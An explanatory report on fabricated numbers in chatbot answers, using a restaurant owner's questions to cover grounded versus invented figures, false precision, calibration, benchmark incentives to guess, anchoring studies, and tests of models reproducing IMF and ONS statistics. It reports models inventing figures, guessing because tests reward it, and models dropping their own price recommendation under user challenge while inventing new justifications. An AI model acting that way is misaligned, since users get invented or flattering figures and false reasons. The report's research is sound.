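# Fabricated numerical estimates in AI outputs and their influence on human judgment

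## What makes a number fabricated

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give answers full of numbers, such as percentages, prices, dates and odds. Some of these numbers come from a document the model read or a calculation it worked through. Others have no such source but look the same to the reader. Researchers mostly study this problem as part of "hallucination", their term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Numbers deserve separate treatment because digits give the impression that somebody measured something, and because people who see a figure tend to shift their own estimates towards it.

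Suppose a woman who wants to open a restaurant in a small town asks a chatbot about failure rates, start-up costs and her own chances. The chatbot replies that 60 percent of restaurants fail within their first year, that opening one in her town costs $412,000 on average, and that hers has a 37.4 percent chance of lasting five years. It states all three figures confidently in one paragraph, but each needs a different kind of check.

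### A statistic, an estimate and a forecast

The failure rate is a published statistic, meaning that an identifiable body has measured it and released the result, so the user can look it up. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 82.5 percent of accommodation and food services businesses that opened in March 2013 were still operating a year later, so 17.5 percent failed in the first year. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) used the bureau's records to track 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western states over two decades. It found that 17 percent failed in the first year, compared with 19 percent of other service businesses. All these rates are far below the chatbot's 60 percent.

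Looking the figure up is still not trivial, because the answer depends on what counts as failing. *Why Restaurants Fail* (Parsa, Self and colleagues, 2005) reports a rate of 26.16 percent, based on 2,439 health permits in Columbus, Ohio. Any change of legal ownership there requires a new permit, so the study counted a restaurant as a failure even if its owner sold it at a profit. Luo and Stark instead stopped following a business when it was sold. *Restaurant Failure Rate Plunges in 2025*, from Datassential, a company that sells restaurant data, gives a rate of just 0.9 percent, but this looks like an artefact. The company's table of failures at five years also shows 0.9 percent for 2025, against 31.3 percent for 2018, most likely because each entry follows the restaurants that opened in that year and the newest have barely had time to close. A published statistic is therefore usable only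 with its provenance, the record of who measured it, where, when and by what definition.

The second figure can only be an estimate, because the user is unlikely to find a source that has measured the average start-up cost in her town, but there is enough published data for a decent one. *How Much Does It Cost to Open a Restaurant?* (2018), a survey of over 350 independent owners by the trade site RestaurantOwner.com, found a median of $375,000, or $113 per square foot. The trade publication Restaurant Dive broke the same survey down by type of building, giving about $275,000 to renovate an existing restaurant, $425,000 to convert some other space and $650,000 for new construction. If she plans to take over a closed diner of 2,000 square feet, the per-foot figure gives $226,000 and the renovation figure gives $275,000. Both are in 2018 prices, and both come from the site's own members rather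 than a random sample. DoorDash's *How Much Does It Cost to Open a Restaurant in 2026?* still gives the $375,000 median, so she would have to adjust for inflation herself. The result is rough, but she can see every step, and the estimate would change if she planned a bigger dining room or a new building.

Her own restaurant's chance of survival is a forecast, so she cannot look it up in a table. The chatbot's 37.4 percent is a stated probability, a percentage that a model writes in its answer. Only later events can provide evidence about its accuracy, and one outcome provides little. If the restaurant closes in year three, that is consistent with 37.4 percent, but also with 10 or 80 percent. Researchers can score such probabilities only over many forecasts.

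### Fabricated is not the same as false

In this report, a *fabricated number* is a figure that a model presents as fact or estimate although no source, data or calculation produced it. A *grounded number* is one that a reader can trace to a source, a dataset or a calculation that would have given a different result if the facts had been different. The $412,000 is fabricated if the model wrote it because it looked like a plausible cost, but it would be grounded if the model had multiplied a floor area by a surveyed price.

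The word "fabricated" implies no intent to deceive. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, prefers "confabulation" and reports commenters' objection that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The objection is fair, but no neutral word has caught on, and the terms for numerical errors are even less settled. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) notes that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition. The term covers miscounting, miscopying and swapping one number for another, as well as inventing values.

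Some numbers are neither fabricated nor grounded, because models inherit them from people who had no basis for them. For years people have repeated that 90 percent of restaurants fail in their first year. Parsa and colleagues traced the claim to a 2003 television advertisement by American Express and asked the company for its data; the company replied in writing that it could supply none. They also simulated a market of 1,500 restaurants under that failure rate, and it shrank to 254 in twenty years, while the real industry was growing by 3 to 4 percent a year. A chatbot that repeats the 90 percent figure has not invented it, since the figure is common in its training text. But the figure is not grounded either, because the advertisement would presumably have carried the same number even if the facts about restaurants had been different.

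Neither term implies that a number is true or false. If the chatbot had written 17 percent without any basis, the answer would match Luo and Stark exactly and still be fabricated. Such lucky matches are not rare. Someone who picks a whole number between 10 and 30 at random will pick 17 about one time in twenty. Repeating the question exposes the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Even if one of the answers had been correct, it would have had no more basis than the other two.

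Conversely, a number can come from a reliable source and still be the wrong answer. In *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, an article for the small-business advice organisation SCORE, Van Dyke (2025) reports from "2024 data" that 20.4 percent of businesses fail in their first year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the same figure, but for businesses that opened in March 2013 and had closed by March 2014. A chatbot that repeats it as the current rate has copied it correctly but misinforms the user if the rate has since changed.

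Researchers disagree about whether to separate hallucination from factual error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does, giving the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026) instead defines every hallucination as an error, so the 17 percent that was correct by luck would not count as a hallucination. Excluding it seems a mistake if the purpose is to decide how far to rely on the next number from the same system.

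*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two tests for judging an answer against a short reference answer. Under the *faithfulness* test, the answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the *correctness* test, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific enough to check and turns out to be false. The tests give different results when an answer adds something true that the reference does not support. If the reference is "17 percent" and a chatbot writes "17 percent, and the median restaurant lasts about four and a half years", the addition is correct according to Luo and Stark's figures, but the answer fails the faithfulness test. Valjakka and colleagues compared automated graders with human labels of correctness on 900 answers, and found that graders that tested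 for faithfulness erred mostly by flagging answers that the human had passed.

Both tests compare the finished answer with something outside it, so neither can detect fabrication in the sense used here, which depends on how the model produced the number. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) comes closer by proposing to judge whether a response was appropriate given the information available to the model, as well as whether it was accurate. But a model can have the right information and still fabricate a number. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes "semantic illusions", in which a model gets a fact wrong in one context but right when asked an equivalent question. For example, a chatbot might correctly answer 17 percent when asked for a figure directly, but write 60 percent in the middle of a long business plan. The 60 percent would still be fabricated,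 because the model did not get it from the fact it had learned.

### Tokens, retrieval and calibration

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or short groups of digits. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the system picks one. "37.4%" may take four or five such steps, none of which requires a measurement. A number written this way is not necessarily made up, because the model can reproduce a figure that appeared often in its training data, or write out a calculation step by step and copy down the result. Kalai and colleagues warn against inferring fabrication from the process alone, since people also produce one word at a time, whether or not what they say is true.

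Many chatbots can also search the web or read documents before they answer, which engineers call *retrieval*. Retrieval can ground a number in a source, but the model may still misreport the source, and the source may be wrong. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, notes that models sometimes cite the right dataset and present the wrong figure. *Restaurant survival rate by state* (2026), a web page of business statistics, puts the share of restaurants that close within a year at 60 percent and lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a source, although the bureau's own figure for the sector is 17.5 percent. The 60 percent in the example might therefore be the model's invention or a faithful copy of this page. The user cannot tell which from the sentence alone, so she doesn't know whether she needs to find a source for the number or a better source than the one the model used.

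*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives each of 1,000 restaurants a 40 percent chance of surviving and about 400 survive, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, not of a single number. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table shows 55.3 percent of accommodation and food businesses still open after five years. A model that gave every one of them a 55 percent chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in telling a good plan from a bad one.

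Whether models are calibrated depends on the task. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their probability of being correct. An open question about one restaurant in one town is unlike either question format, so good results on those formats are weak support for the 37.4 percent.

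### False precision

The decimal in that figure is a separate problem. *False precision* means giving more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence behind a number can support. Someone who says "about a third" means something like 30 to 37 percent, while someone who says "37.4 percent" implies that 37.3 and 37.5 are worse answers. Estimating a rate near 37 percent to the nearest tenth of a point would take records on roughly 3.6 million comparable restaurants, by the usual formula for a margin of error. Luo and Stark had records on 81,000, from a near-complete census of eight states over twenty years, and most of those restaurants would not resemble hers. With a thousand comparable restaurants, the margin would be three points either way.

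Grounded numbers can also be too precise for how they are used. The 26.16 percent from Columbus is exact for the 2,439 permits counted, but for estimating the rate in another town in another decade, the two decimal places are useless, and the 6 before them probably is too. A fabricated number can also be round. "About a third" with no evidence behind it is as much an invention as 37.4, though it is less specific. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a student bluffing about an unknown date in an exam tends to write "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

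### People also give odds without data

People also constantly give estimates without a dataset or formula. A banker who has watched restaurants come and go on the same street for twenty years may say "I'd give it 45 percent". Statisticians call this a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone expects an event, and consider it respectable. One could fairly object that if the banker's number is legitimate, the chatbot's should be too.

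The banker's number is legitimate if stated reasons produced it and new evidence would change it. For example, the banker might start from the fact that a little over half of food businesses reach five years. Luo and Stark found a median life of 4.5 years for restaurants overall but 3.75 for those that opened with five or fewer employees. This restaurant will open with four, so the banker lowers the estimate to below half, then raises it a little because the owner has run a kitchen before. The result is 45 percent or, better, "a bit under half", and it would fall if the landlord then refused a long lease. This is a loose calculation, but different facts would have changed the result, so it meets the definition of a grounded number. Applying data from other restaurants to this one is still a judgment, and Luo and Stark call even the assumption that failures are random "an epistemic leap".

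The same test applies to people, and many of their numbers fail it, including the exam bluff and the 90 percent advertisement. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot. It will readily give reasons for 37.4 percent, but those reasons come from the same process as the number, and it could justify 25 or 60 percent just as plausibly. Reasons given before the number are better evidence than reasons given after it, though they may not have determined it either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models sources that contained impossible statistics. The models sometimes questioned the statistics in their written reasoning, but then typically endorsed the source anyway.

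The user can test the number by changing the facts. She can open a fresh conversation and change the staff from four to twenty-five, which on Luo and Stark's evidence should raise the odds, or change only the restaurant's name, which should not affect them. She can also ask the identical question five times. If the answers range from 30 to 60 percent on the same facts, or stay at 37.4 whatever she changes, the stated reasons are not producing the figure. If the number moves sensibly, that is weaker evidence that the reasons are producing it, because a model may have learned from its training text that bigger restaurants have higher odds without learning how much higher.

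## How a language model comes to write a figure

Suppose the chatbot is answering the restaurant owner's question about start-up costs without searching the web, and has so far written "opening a restaurant in your town costs about $". The next token is most likely to be digits, because digits nearly always follow a dollar sign in the training text. The system picks one token, perhaps "412", adds it to the text and runs the model again. A comma is now very likely, and after it "000" is more likely than "377", because people usually round such costs. The system can produce the whole figure, $412,000, without looking up or adding up any costs.

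The same procedure produces correct figures when the training text determines them. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next in a vast collection of text. Thousands of pages give the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second, so after "299,792," the model assigns nearly all the probability to "458". Few pages or none give the average cost of opening a restaurant in one small town, so the model spreads its probability over many amounts. Because it has learned what such amounts look like, the result has a plausible number of digits, the customary rounding and probably the right order of magnitude, but nothing in the training text determined whether it would be $412,000 or $290,000.

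Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A start-up cost is easier to guess than a birthday, because it depends on floor area, rents and other things that the training text also covers.

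The way the system picks tokens affects whether repeating a question will reveal a guess. If it always takes the most probable token, it will write the same invented cost every time. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random, favouring the more probable ones, so a guess tends to vary from one conversation to the next. But five identical answers do not rule out a guess, because a model that puts 70 percent of its probability on one amount will still give that amount five times in a row about one time in six.

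### Recall and guesswork in economic statistics

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England staff paper, shows that the same models both recall figures and guess them. It compares official data for 3,142 US counties with open-weight models' completions of unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". For population, Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, wrote the exact figure for many counties, especially the populous ones. For less familiar statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, which it reused across many counties. Picking likely tokens should produce roughly this pattern, because a rate that is slightly more probable than nearby values for a hundred counties can come out as the answer for all of them.

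Buckmann and colleagues then looked for better estimates inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. The researchers recorded the 4,096 numbers at the 25th of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, after the last word of the prompt, and fitted a linear formula that converts them into an estimate of the statistic. They fitted the formula on counties in some states and tested it on counties in others.

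The formula ranked the counties much more accurately than the written answers for uncommon statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, but the written answers were as good or better for population and unemployment. The researchers scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order and 0 when their order is unrelated to the true one. Across the county data and a similar set of US companies, the formula's rank correlation was on average 0.16 higher for the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

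The paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", gives the models slightly too much credit, because the formula was fitted using true values for other counties, usually at least a few dozen, while the written answers had no such help. But rank correlation ignores the general level of the estimates, so the formula cannot have done better merely by learning the typical arrears rate. The hidden state must contain information about individual counties that does not reach the written answer. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training against hallucination may have made models less likely or less able to make educated guesses, though they did not test this. A model that wrote out its reasoning first did better than a comparable model that answered directly, but still worse than the formula.

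A bad written figure is therefore weak evidence that the model has no relevant information. This does little to help someone using a commercial chatbot, who sees only the text because the leading providers do not give access to hidden states.

### A preference for small digits

One might expect a model with no firm basis for a digit to fall back on the digits it has seen most often. In most collections of real figures, small first digits are more common than large ones. By Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. For example, a town that grows by a steady percentage each year has to double to go from 10,000 people to 20,000, but needs to grow only 11 percent to go from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population begins with a 1 for far longer than with a 9.

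Shao and colleagues confirmed that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely follow the Benford pattern. They then tested six open-weight models on seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, whose correct answers contained every digit from 0 to 9 equally often. A model with no preference would write each digit 10 percent of the time. One of the models, Mistral-7B, often wrote 1 more than 12 percent of the time and wrote 8 and 9 too rarely. The skew was stronger in its wrong answers, where the first incorrect digits came close to the Benford pattern. Llama 3.1 8B made a similar error in copying a number. When asked to double the last term of a sequence ending in 1.81 and 8.26, it took the last term to be 1.81.

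To find where the model's bias towards small digits arises, the researchers checked which digit it would have written if it had stopped at each layer. The bias appeared mostly in the last few layers, and they traced it to neurons there, small units that each push the output towards certain tokens. How strongly these neurons promoted each digit correlated at 0.949 with how often that digit appeared in the training text.

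Shao and colleagues' last experiment is less convincing. They switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and the models wrote fewer 1s. On problems about finding roots, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. But accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points across four models and four kinds of problem. On linear equations, the intervention corrected 5.05 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, yet accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must have spoiled about 4.4 percent that had been right. Shao and colleagues treat the corrections as evidence that digit preference causes errors, but any disturbance to the model could also correct and spoil answers in similar numbers. They are more careful about the training text, and say that proving it causes the preference would require training models on altered text. They tested models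 with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the size of the effect in today's leading systems is unknown.

This test also has limited bearing on invented statistics. A preference for small digits was a fault here because the researchers had made all digits equally common. Real costs and populations begin with small digits more often, so the same preference is reasonable when a model guesses an unknown cost. It does harm when the model could copy or work out the correct digit.

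### What specialised training can add

Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on text from their own field, in the hope that it will become more reliable there. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this on summaries of financial text. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights. The first was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the second on about 3,500 examples that added financial questions and calculations. The original model and both fine-tuned versions then summarised 240 passages, 80 from companies' annual filings and 160 synthetic.

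A program flagged any summary containing an amount of money that it could not find in the passage. It flagged 5.4 percent of the original model's summaries, 82.5 percent of the first fine-tuned version's and 90.8 percent of the second's. (The paper's abstract gives 98 percent for the second version, but its tables give 90.8.) Most of the original model's flagged summaries were false alarms, in which it had correctly copied a dollar amount from a filing. The comparison is more reliable for the 120 passages that contained no amounts, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. The original model gave an amount in 0.8 percent of these summaries, the first fine-tuned version in 96.7 percent and the second in 90.0 percent.

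One passage reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142 percent but gave no dollar figures. The original model kept the 142 percent and added nothing. The first fine-tuned version wrote that the company had revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13 percent and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. It used the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" in 97 percent of its summaries, whatever the passage was about. The second version put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. The models had apparently learned that a financial summary mentions revenue and cash flow, and they filled the gaps from a small stock of amounts, so these figures are not really guesses about the company.

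Li and Liu also conclude that practice in calculation makes invention worse, but their evidence is mixed. The share of summaries the program flagged rose from 82.5 to 90.8 percent overall, but fell from 96.7 to 90.0 percent for passages without amounts. The entire increase came from passages that contained amounts, where the program was also most likely to raise false alarms. To check whether the quantity of training was responsible, they fine-tuned another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. The program flagged only 64.6 percent of that version's summaries, but the version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for inventions. The safer conclusion is that better arithmetic does not prevent invention. A version trained only on calculations got within 1 percent of the right answer on 32 percent of 50 problems, compared with none for the original model,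 but none of its training examples showed when to leave a number out.

The experiment tested one small model on one kind of task, after training it on material that the researchers wrote themselves. Li and Liu note that different training text would have produced different default amounts, and that larger models might invent figures less often or invent more plausible ones. The rates of 80 or 90 percent should not be generalized to all financial chatbots. The experiment does show that training on about a thousand examples can be enough to make a model stop leaving out numbers it does not have.

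### The incentive to guess

The original model in that experiment shows that such a habit can exist, but models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing a statistic correctly, guessing on 1,000 such questions would score about 100 points, with no penalty for the roughly 900 false figures, while admitting ignorance would score none. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

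The calculation changes if mistakes lose points. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and c the penalty for an error, with a blank still worth zero. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, with three points more than 75 percent, and with nine points more than 90 percent. At a penalty of three, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, while a blank scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in the question so that a model can apply the right threshold.

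The remedy depends on how well a model can judge its own chances of being right. Suppose it rates an answer as 80 percent likely to be right when the true chance is 60 percent. With a penalty of three points it will answer, since 80 percent is above the 75 percent needed to break even, and lose 0.6 points on average. For numerical questions, a test may accept any figure within, say, 10 percent of the truth, which makes a guess of the right general size more likely to score and so increases the penalty needed to discourage it.

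The argument explains why guessing would persist despite a developer's efforts to improve a model. It does not measure how much guessing comes from test scores and how much from the training text, where people seldom write a sentence about a cost and leave the amount blank.

### A number already in the prompt

Real prompts, unlike the one considered so far, often contain figures that could influence the answer, such as a budget, a competitor's price or the user's own guess. Psychologists call a number an anchor when it shifts a later judgment towards it, and they have studied this effect in people for decades.

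Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for it in 11 models, using 100 questions that they call SynAnchors. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, then asked for the answer itself. One example is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an anchoring index:

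index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose the anchors were 500 and 2,500 fjords, and the median answers were 900 and 1,700. The index would be 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. In studies of people, the index is usually about 0.4 to 0.6.

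The other 40 questions followed a statement with an irrelevant number. For example, a question about how much a pelican weighs might follow a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 for the first type, or an average change of more than 20 percent for the second.

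By this standard, anchors affected between 22 and 61 percent of the questions, depending on the model. The most affected model was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. The least affected were Qwen3-235B, at 22 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, at 25 percent, both reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the larger models, irrelevant numbers generally had less effect than relevant ones. Anchors affected GPT-4o on 37 percent of the higher-or-lower questions but only 13 percent of those with an irrelevant number. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

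The scoring probably overstates the problem somewhat. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index, so they counted a question as anchored even when a high anchor pushed the answers down. The average change of 20 percent also includes ordinary variation between answers, although the significance test should remove some of these cases.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the result depends on such choices. Vaccaro ran an anchoring experiment in every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of them. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. By reporting only a few selected versions,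 someone could appear to show that models anchor just as people do, or that they don't anchor at all. Vaccaro uses this to argue for publishing an experiment's design before running it, and draws no conclusion about whether anchoring in models is real. Because the results varied so much, a single percentage for how often models anchor, including the 22 to 61 percent above, is a poor guide to how often they would anchor with a different prompt.

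### Asking for several estimates

Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them might weaken an anchor. In some studies of people, the average of one person's repeated guesses was closer to the truth than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave either one number or five numbers with weights that added up to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a single estimate of 2 percent for the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

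For the anchoring questions, Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, and told the models that a random-number generator had produced them. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the anchors almost completely, with an index of 0.95 on a scale of ratios. Asking for five estimates lowered its index to 0.34, but raised the index of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, from 0.04 to 0.20. The anchors barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when they gave a single number. These results are descriptive averages, not formal tests. In preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for it. A model that can recall the right figure doesn't need an anchor, so GPT-6.1 Sol's resistance to anchors may not extend to questions like the restaurant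 owner's, where there is no figure to recall.

Jhang also examined four other biases, and planned 45 tests in advance. Eleven confirmed a difference in some direction, but only one difference was clearly bigger than the minimum Jhang had set beforehand as worth caring about. In that test, the prompt said that something had happened and then asked how probable it was, so the correct answer was 100 percent. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates instead of one moved its answers about 10 points further from 100.

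A follow-up experiment suggests that asking a model to attach weights to its estimates changes the estimates themselves. The request raised three measures of error by between 2 and 4 percentage points, whereas using the weights instead of a plain average on the same set of estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 point. The five estimates are also far from independent, because the model writes them in one reply and the earlier ones are part of its input when it writes the later ones. If the first is close to the anchor, the others probably will be too.

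Telling the model to be rational does not achieve much more. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) told models from 2023 and 2024 to think of themselves as rational investors before answering classic questions about judgment and choice. The models' answers became modestly more rational.

### When the user's guess comes back

In most of these experiments, the anchor came from no one in particular. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef studied a situation much closer to ordinary use, in which the person asking has a number in mind. They collected more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini for the price of a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. When the prompt included no suggested price, Claude recommended $64 on average and GPT $57.

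In one version of the experiment, the first prompt mentioned that someone had suggested a price. In another, the model first recommended its own price, and the user then replied "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and named the suggested price and who had proposed it. If the model did not adopt that price, the user challenged it up to four more times, each time more insistently. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that exactly matched the suggestion. The researchers set the moderate suggestions separately for each model, based on the price it usually recommended.

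| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: in first prompt | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: in first prompt | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 / $47 | 23.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| $160 / $160 | 0 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
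| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude almost never adopted a price of $100 when it appeared in the first prompt, but adopted it nearly two-thirds of the time after a single challenge. It also changed its reasons. In one conversation, it recommended $48 for a shirt as a competitive price for a new brand. When the user replied that an intern had suggested $160, Claude switched to $160 and explained that the cotton, the certification and the guarantee put the shirt in the luxury tier, although the product description had not changed.

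Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a single "Are you sure?" is often enough to overturn Claude's recommendation. This goes a little beyond their experiment, in which the question always came with a rival price. Without one, the question might have had less effect, or might have led Claude to some other price.

They also conclude that a challenge moves both models more than an early suggestion does. The exact matches in the table are misleading on this point for GPT, which tended to settle near a suggested price rather than on it. When the first prompt mentioned $70, 85 percent of GPT's recommendations came within $2 of that price. When the $70 came up only afterwards, about 69 percent had reached that range after up to five challenges. So for moderate suggestions, GPT seems to have been at least as easy to influence at the start as by later challenges, though it resisted extreme prices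 under pressure better than Claude did.

The source named for the suggestion also mattered. When the first prompt proposed $52, Claude lowered its average price by $2.66 if the suggestion was attributed to an intern, $3.64 if to another language model, and $7.92 if to the consulting firm McKinsey. GPT's responses did not consistently follow the authority of the source. Leaving information out of the product description did not make either model more cautious about suggestions. When the description omitted the target profit margin and the cost of winning customers, Claude adopted the $78 suggestion outright in 27 percent of cases, up from 15 percent.

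Suppose a manager thinks $70 is about right and asks GPT for a second opinion. If she leaves her figure out of the prompt, the average reply is $57, and the $13 difference might make her reconsider. If she mentions the $70, the average reply is about $68. She then seems to have two separate analyses that nearly agree, although much of the second came from the first. She will not be able to tell this from the written justification, which will be about cotton and competitors.

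Repeating the question would not expose the problem either, and could hide it. Without a suggestion, 33 percent of Claude's recommendations were exactly $65. When the first prompt included a $65 suggestion attributed to McKinsey, the share rose to 68 percent. The answers became more consistent even though the suggestion added no new information about the shirt.

The restaurant owner can do the same thing by accident. If she writes that she has $450,000 to spend and asks what opening will cost, her budget is in the prompt before the model writes its estimate. A reply of $430,000 might then be a fair estimate for her kind of restaurant, or it might mostly reflect her budget. She can check by describing the restaurant in a new conversation without mentioning the money.

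## What happens when a chatbot is asked for a published statistic

Published statistics are the easiest numbers to test a chatbot on because the right answer is already public. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran such a test on its own figures.

### The IMF's test

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could reproduce numbers from the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly report of growth figures and forecasts for most of the world's economies. They asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue. They entered this prompt ten times in one conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation into which they had loaded the latest issue. ChatGPT was correct 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate ones,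 and 14 percent with the report loaded, according to results quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

These percentages must be shares of something smaller than whole tables, because ten tables scored as right or wrong can only give multiples of 10 percent, and five tables multiples of 20. The scoring most likely counted individual figures, and a complete table has 56. If so, someone who asked for the table in a new conversation got, on average, nine or ten correct growth rates and about 46 wrong ones.

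The fact that all three scores are low is better evidence than their order. ChatGPT can copy its earlier tables within a conversation, so ten replies may amount to one reply repeated with small changes. The five replies with the report loaded have the same weakness, so the difference between 14 and 17 percent doesn't show that supplying the source makes the answers worse. Still, ChatGPT got most of the figures wrong in that conversation even though it had the source.

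*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, an earlier set of IMF slides (Tebrake, 2025), gives one example of how large an error can be. A request for government debt relative to GDP returned 117.1. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* has 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets. The answer was 5 percent too low for gross debt and 20 percent too high for net debt, and few readers would notice either error. Tebrake fears that people will ignore the disclaimers because the results look plausible. The IMF's own tool, also called StatGPT, avoids the problem by having the model write a database query instead of the number.

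### Where a wrong statistic comes from

The model could have produced the incorrect 117.1 in several ways. It may have had no memory of the figure and made up a plausible one, when it could have searched or declined to answer. Only that would be fabrication. The model may instead have given a real figure from another edition or based on another definition, such as an older estimate of gross debt. It may also have had the right table but read the wrong row or column, or made a mistake in a later calculation.

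The IMF's percentages combine all of these. Growth rates for past years change between editions as countries revise their accounts, so a model that copied every figure from the previous edition would also have been marked wrong on some of them.

A much smaller British trial is more useful for understanding causes because its report includes the answers. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes how Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year before the web existed because few sites would carry the figures. The table shows some of the answers from 4 and 5 June 2025, below the official figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

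| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first try | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
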